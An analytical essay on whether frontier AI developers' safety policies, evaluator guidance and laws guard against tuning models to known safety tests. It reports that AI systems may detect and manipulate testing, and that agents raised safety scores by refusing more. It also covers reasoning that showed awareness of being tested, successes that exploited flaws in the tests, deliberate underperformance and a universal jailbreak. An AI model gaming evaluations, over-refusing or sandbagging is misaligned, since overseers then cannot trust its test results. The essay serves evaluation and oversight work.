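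Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It pairs levels of capability, such as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, with protections for each level. It does not name the tests that show whether a model has reached a level. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about them, and expects a developer to make a strong argument for safety from the evidence it has.

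That evidence goes into Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report must include the results of capability and alignment evaluations, "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", and Anthropic decides what is appropriate. The policy has no rules on keeping tests from the people who train the model, disclosing training data that resembles a test, or letting outsiders repeat the company's tests. A disclosure like the one about Claude Sonnet 4.5's look-alike scenarios would therefore be voluntary.

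Anthropic warns that AI may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and wants anyone who assesses the most capable models to consider that AI systems may have tampered with the evidence. Neither passage addresses how a model's training team might make tests unreliable.

Two of Anthropic's plans could expose tuning to known tests, although the company gives other reasons for them. It intends to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution. That search could also find training scenarios that resemble a test. Anthropic also wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Measuring this requires comparing the red team's results with the participants', which would also reveal a safeguard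 fitted to the red team's usual methods.

### Who checks Anthropic's reports

Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports. Its policy requires a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review at any time.

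The reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They get a nearly complete report and publish their opinion on its reasoning and whether it contains enough information. The policy does not call for them to run tests. A reviewer might ask whether anybody trained on scenarios like the honeypots, but would have to rely on the answer they were given. Reviews of this kind can still be critical. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of a risk report while affirming that the risk was low.

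Anthropic may remove details of its training methods from the public version of the report as trade secrets, and those details would include any overlap between training and tests. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Roughly once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. But the policy has no clause against training on test-like data, so an employee who noticed a team doing this would have no breach to report, and the outside check would not cover it either.

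### Why Anthropic stopped naming tests in advance

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more specific about tests. The second, in October 2024, replaced "prespecified evaluations" with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to Anthropic's record of changes, it did this because tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because the most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one was impractical.

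Anthropic's 2023 policy specified some placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own. In the policy's first year, Anthropic tested its models on updated tasks instead, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one reading of the policy would have required the company to amend it first. The company believes the new tests were stronger, which is plausible, since a placeholder is meant to be replaced. But an outsider who knows only that the test changed can't tell whether the new one is stronger or easier for the model to pass. Publishing the reason for the change before the result would help.

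The present policy lets Anthropic change the thresholds too. In 2026 it revised its threshold for AI research in April and July, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. Anthropic says the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Part of that threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, rather than in researchers' productivity, and AI must plausibly be responsible for much of the increase.

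Thezvi objects to Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, and a speed-up in research does not translate directly into the measure in Anthropic's policy. Both sides can therefore accept the estimate and still disagree about whether the model crossed the threshold.

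The biology results raise a similar problem. Graders estimated that the work experts did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken them 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below its threshold for novel weapons. Thezvi agreed, but complained, as quoted earlier, that Anthropic had not stated a trigger. Thezvi's earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concluded that it rests on trust.

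### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets more in advance, because each automated test has an indicative threshold. This makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing a score, but it also means everyone who works on the model knows what score to aim for. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the framework as combining these tests with deeper assessments that involve experts and outside researchers. It is harder to tune a model to those assessments, though their value depends on how much the outsiders' methods vary from one release to the next.

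Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also includes model evaluations, according to Business Standard. Google's advice to keep assurance datasets away from the model's developers comes from its voluntary guide for other companies.

### What Anthropic recommends to other developers

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. It lists the decisions that such tests inform, which include whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. The company therefore uses safety tests both to judge models and to decide how to train them. A developer should fix the faults it finds, but a test stops being held out when its results guide training. In its opening account of what the tests are for, Anthropic does not suggest using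 separate sets of tests for the two purposes.

Anthropic's advice on testing addresses leakage. According to Business Standard, the company recommends new and varied test data so that a model can't score well by recognising questions from its training. In its criteria for tests of users' wellbeing, Anthropic also advises test builders to avoid contamination. Neither piece of advice explains how different the new questions should be, so following it might reveal leakage but not training on the test distribution.

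Other recommendations make tuning to the tests harder, though that isn't their purpose. Anthropic suggests replacing fixed scripts with conversations in which one AI model plays the user and reacts to the tested model's answers. In one example, the user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and the questions gradually reveal a romance scam. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. A developer can't train on the exact conversation because it unfolds differently each time, but a model that always plays the scammer in much the same way would eventually become predictable.

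Anthropic also wants developers to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers, so that a model can't score well just by refusing more. AI agents in Anthropic's own experiment raised safety scores that way. Anthropic warns that an AI judge may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning. It advises checking the judge against human experts, which would catch this error.

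Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists three steps that Anthropic wants developers to take first: define what they want to measure, check AI judges against people, and report uncertainty. The list doesn't include keeping the test away from the training team. Anthropic also advises developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results, which conflicts to some extent with keeping tests fresh. A developer could publish the settings, the scoring rules and a few retired questions, and let an outside group run the remaining questions.

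### What OpenAI asks of outside evaluators

In May 2026, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which advises the outside organisations that test its models. The playbook counts "close variants" of the test tasks as contamination, along with answers that the model finds online during the test. It advises evaluators to "prefer private or newly constructed tasks where possible", check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it, and report what they found.

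OpenAI's playbook addresses leakage more directly than the other company documents, but it leaves the checking for leaks to evaluators, who are least able to do it. They can ask a model to recite a task, though a failure to recite it is weak evidence that the task hasn't leaked. OpenAI could search its training data for the task, but it doesn't promise in the playbook to do so.

The playbook also covers some kinds of test better than others. Among the reasons a model might look less capable than it is, it lists refusals, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance by the model, but not a developer training the model to forget little more than the tested facts.

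OpenAI's advice is stronger for safeguards. It wants evaluators to use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount, and a filter tuned to last year's jailbreaks would do badly against such an attack. It cites UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, in which experts built their own software around the model and found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests in the test. OpenAI had supplied those requests, but this matters little because the safeguards failed. If they had held, readers would have needed to know whether OpenAI had already used the same requests to train them.

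The playbook excludes tests of misalignment and propensity because, according to a footnote, they need more work. Anthropic's look-alike training improved the score on tests of this kind but changed little else.

### What an evaluator can learn about training

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it sought assurances from OpenAI about how the company had trained the model. Such assurances can provide information that no test of a finished model can, although the evaluator usually has to take the developer's word.

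According to its playbook, OpenAI now gives evaluators advice on drawing out a model's full abilities and asks them to run at least one baseline with Codex. Evaluators who need to look for deception or evaluation awareness also get access to the model's written reasoning, which METR and Apollo Research have used in their tests of OpenAI models since GPT-5. The playbook doesn't include assurances about training, so an evaluator who wants them has to negotiate for them.

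Access to a model's reasoning is still valuable. Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly anyway, which was reassuring, but in 52% of cases its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that this was an alignment test, compared with none in a version of the test without that incentive. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and disqualified successes that exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours.

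Neither check would show that a developer had trained on scenarios like the test. To find out, the evaluator would need to ask how the training overlapped with the test and how the scores were used, which the disclosures discussed earlier left open, and who had access to the test items. A developer could answer without revealing its methods in detail, and a written answer could at least be checked later.

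### Official codes and laws

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most powerful models, and an appendix sets standards for testing them. Evaluations must be reproducible and have both internal validity, meaning the result is sound for the test itself, and external validity, meaning it holds outside the test.

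These standards give a regulator grounds to object to an overfitted test. Leaked questions undermine internal validity, and if a filter stops only the jailbreaks in the suite, its test results lack external validity. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. An evaluator who brings new tests would guard against tuning better than one who repeats the developer's tests.

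California's SB 53, passed in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish information. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments that include the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers choose which tests to run. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knowingly described a test as held out after training on it might break that rule. The exception would probably cover a company that did not know about a leak, such as Anthropic when its graders could see its models' reasoning.

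Anthropic says it covers SB 53 and similar laws in separate compliance documents, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is not a full list of its legal duties. State laws may not last. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that, according to thezvi, would have replaced much state AI law with federal rules.

Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It also covers an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor with access to training records could look for test items and near-copies of them, which outside testers cannot do.

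| Document | Status | What bears on tuning to tests | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Voluntary | No specific rule; Risk Reports must include test results | Outside review in some cases, staff reports, yearly check of procedures |
| Anthropic's recommendations | Advice | New and varied test data; documented test settings | None |
| OpenAI's playbook | Advice to evaluators | Private or new tasks where possible; a report on contamination | Evaluators' own tests and access to reasoning |
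| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to the AI Act | Valid and reproducible tests | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Published risk assessments; no misleading statements about risk | Outside readers and the state's attorney general |

### Fixed tests or changing ones

Anthropic argues against fixing tests in advance because the best ones keep changing. As Thezvi complains, this means nobody outside the company can say what result would stop a release. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

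A regulator that took on this role would need to be more predictable than Anthropic's policy. A company about to spend billions of dollars on a model can reasonably expect to know what it must show, and its competitors can reasonably expect the same treatment. Published tests meet both expectations and make models easier to compare. OpenAI's playbook recommends a shared set of tasks for claims that one model does better than another. When METR expanded its own set of tasks, it retested earlier models so that readers could still compare the results.

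A rule can be public while the test questions stay secret, which narrows the disagreement. Learner drivers know which skills the examiner will check and how many mistakes they can make, but they don't know the route. The public rule for a release test could similarly state the harms it covers, the standard of evidence, the number of attempts allowed and the consequences of failing, while the scenarios and methods of attack stay private. It could not describe the attacks in much detail, because the developer would then know where to focus its effort.

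Secret questions make equal treatment harder. Suppose two developers submit models that can each complete half of the tasks in a large pool, and the evaluator draws a separate set of 100 tasks for each. Their scores would differ by ten points or more about one time in six, by chance alone. If the passing threshold fell between their scores, only one company could sell its model. Giving both models the same 100 tasks would remove most of this difference, provided that the same tasks are difficult for both. But the evaluator would have to test both models before either company learned the tasks, and companies rarely finish their models at the same time.
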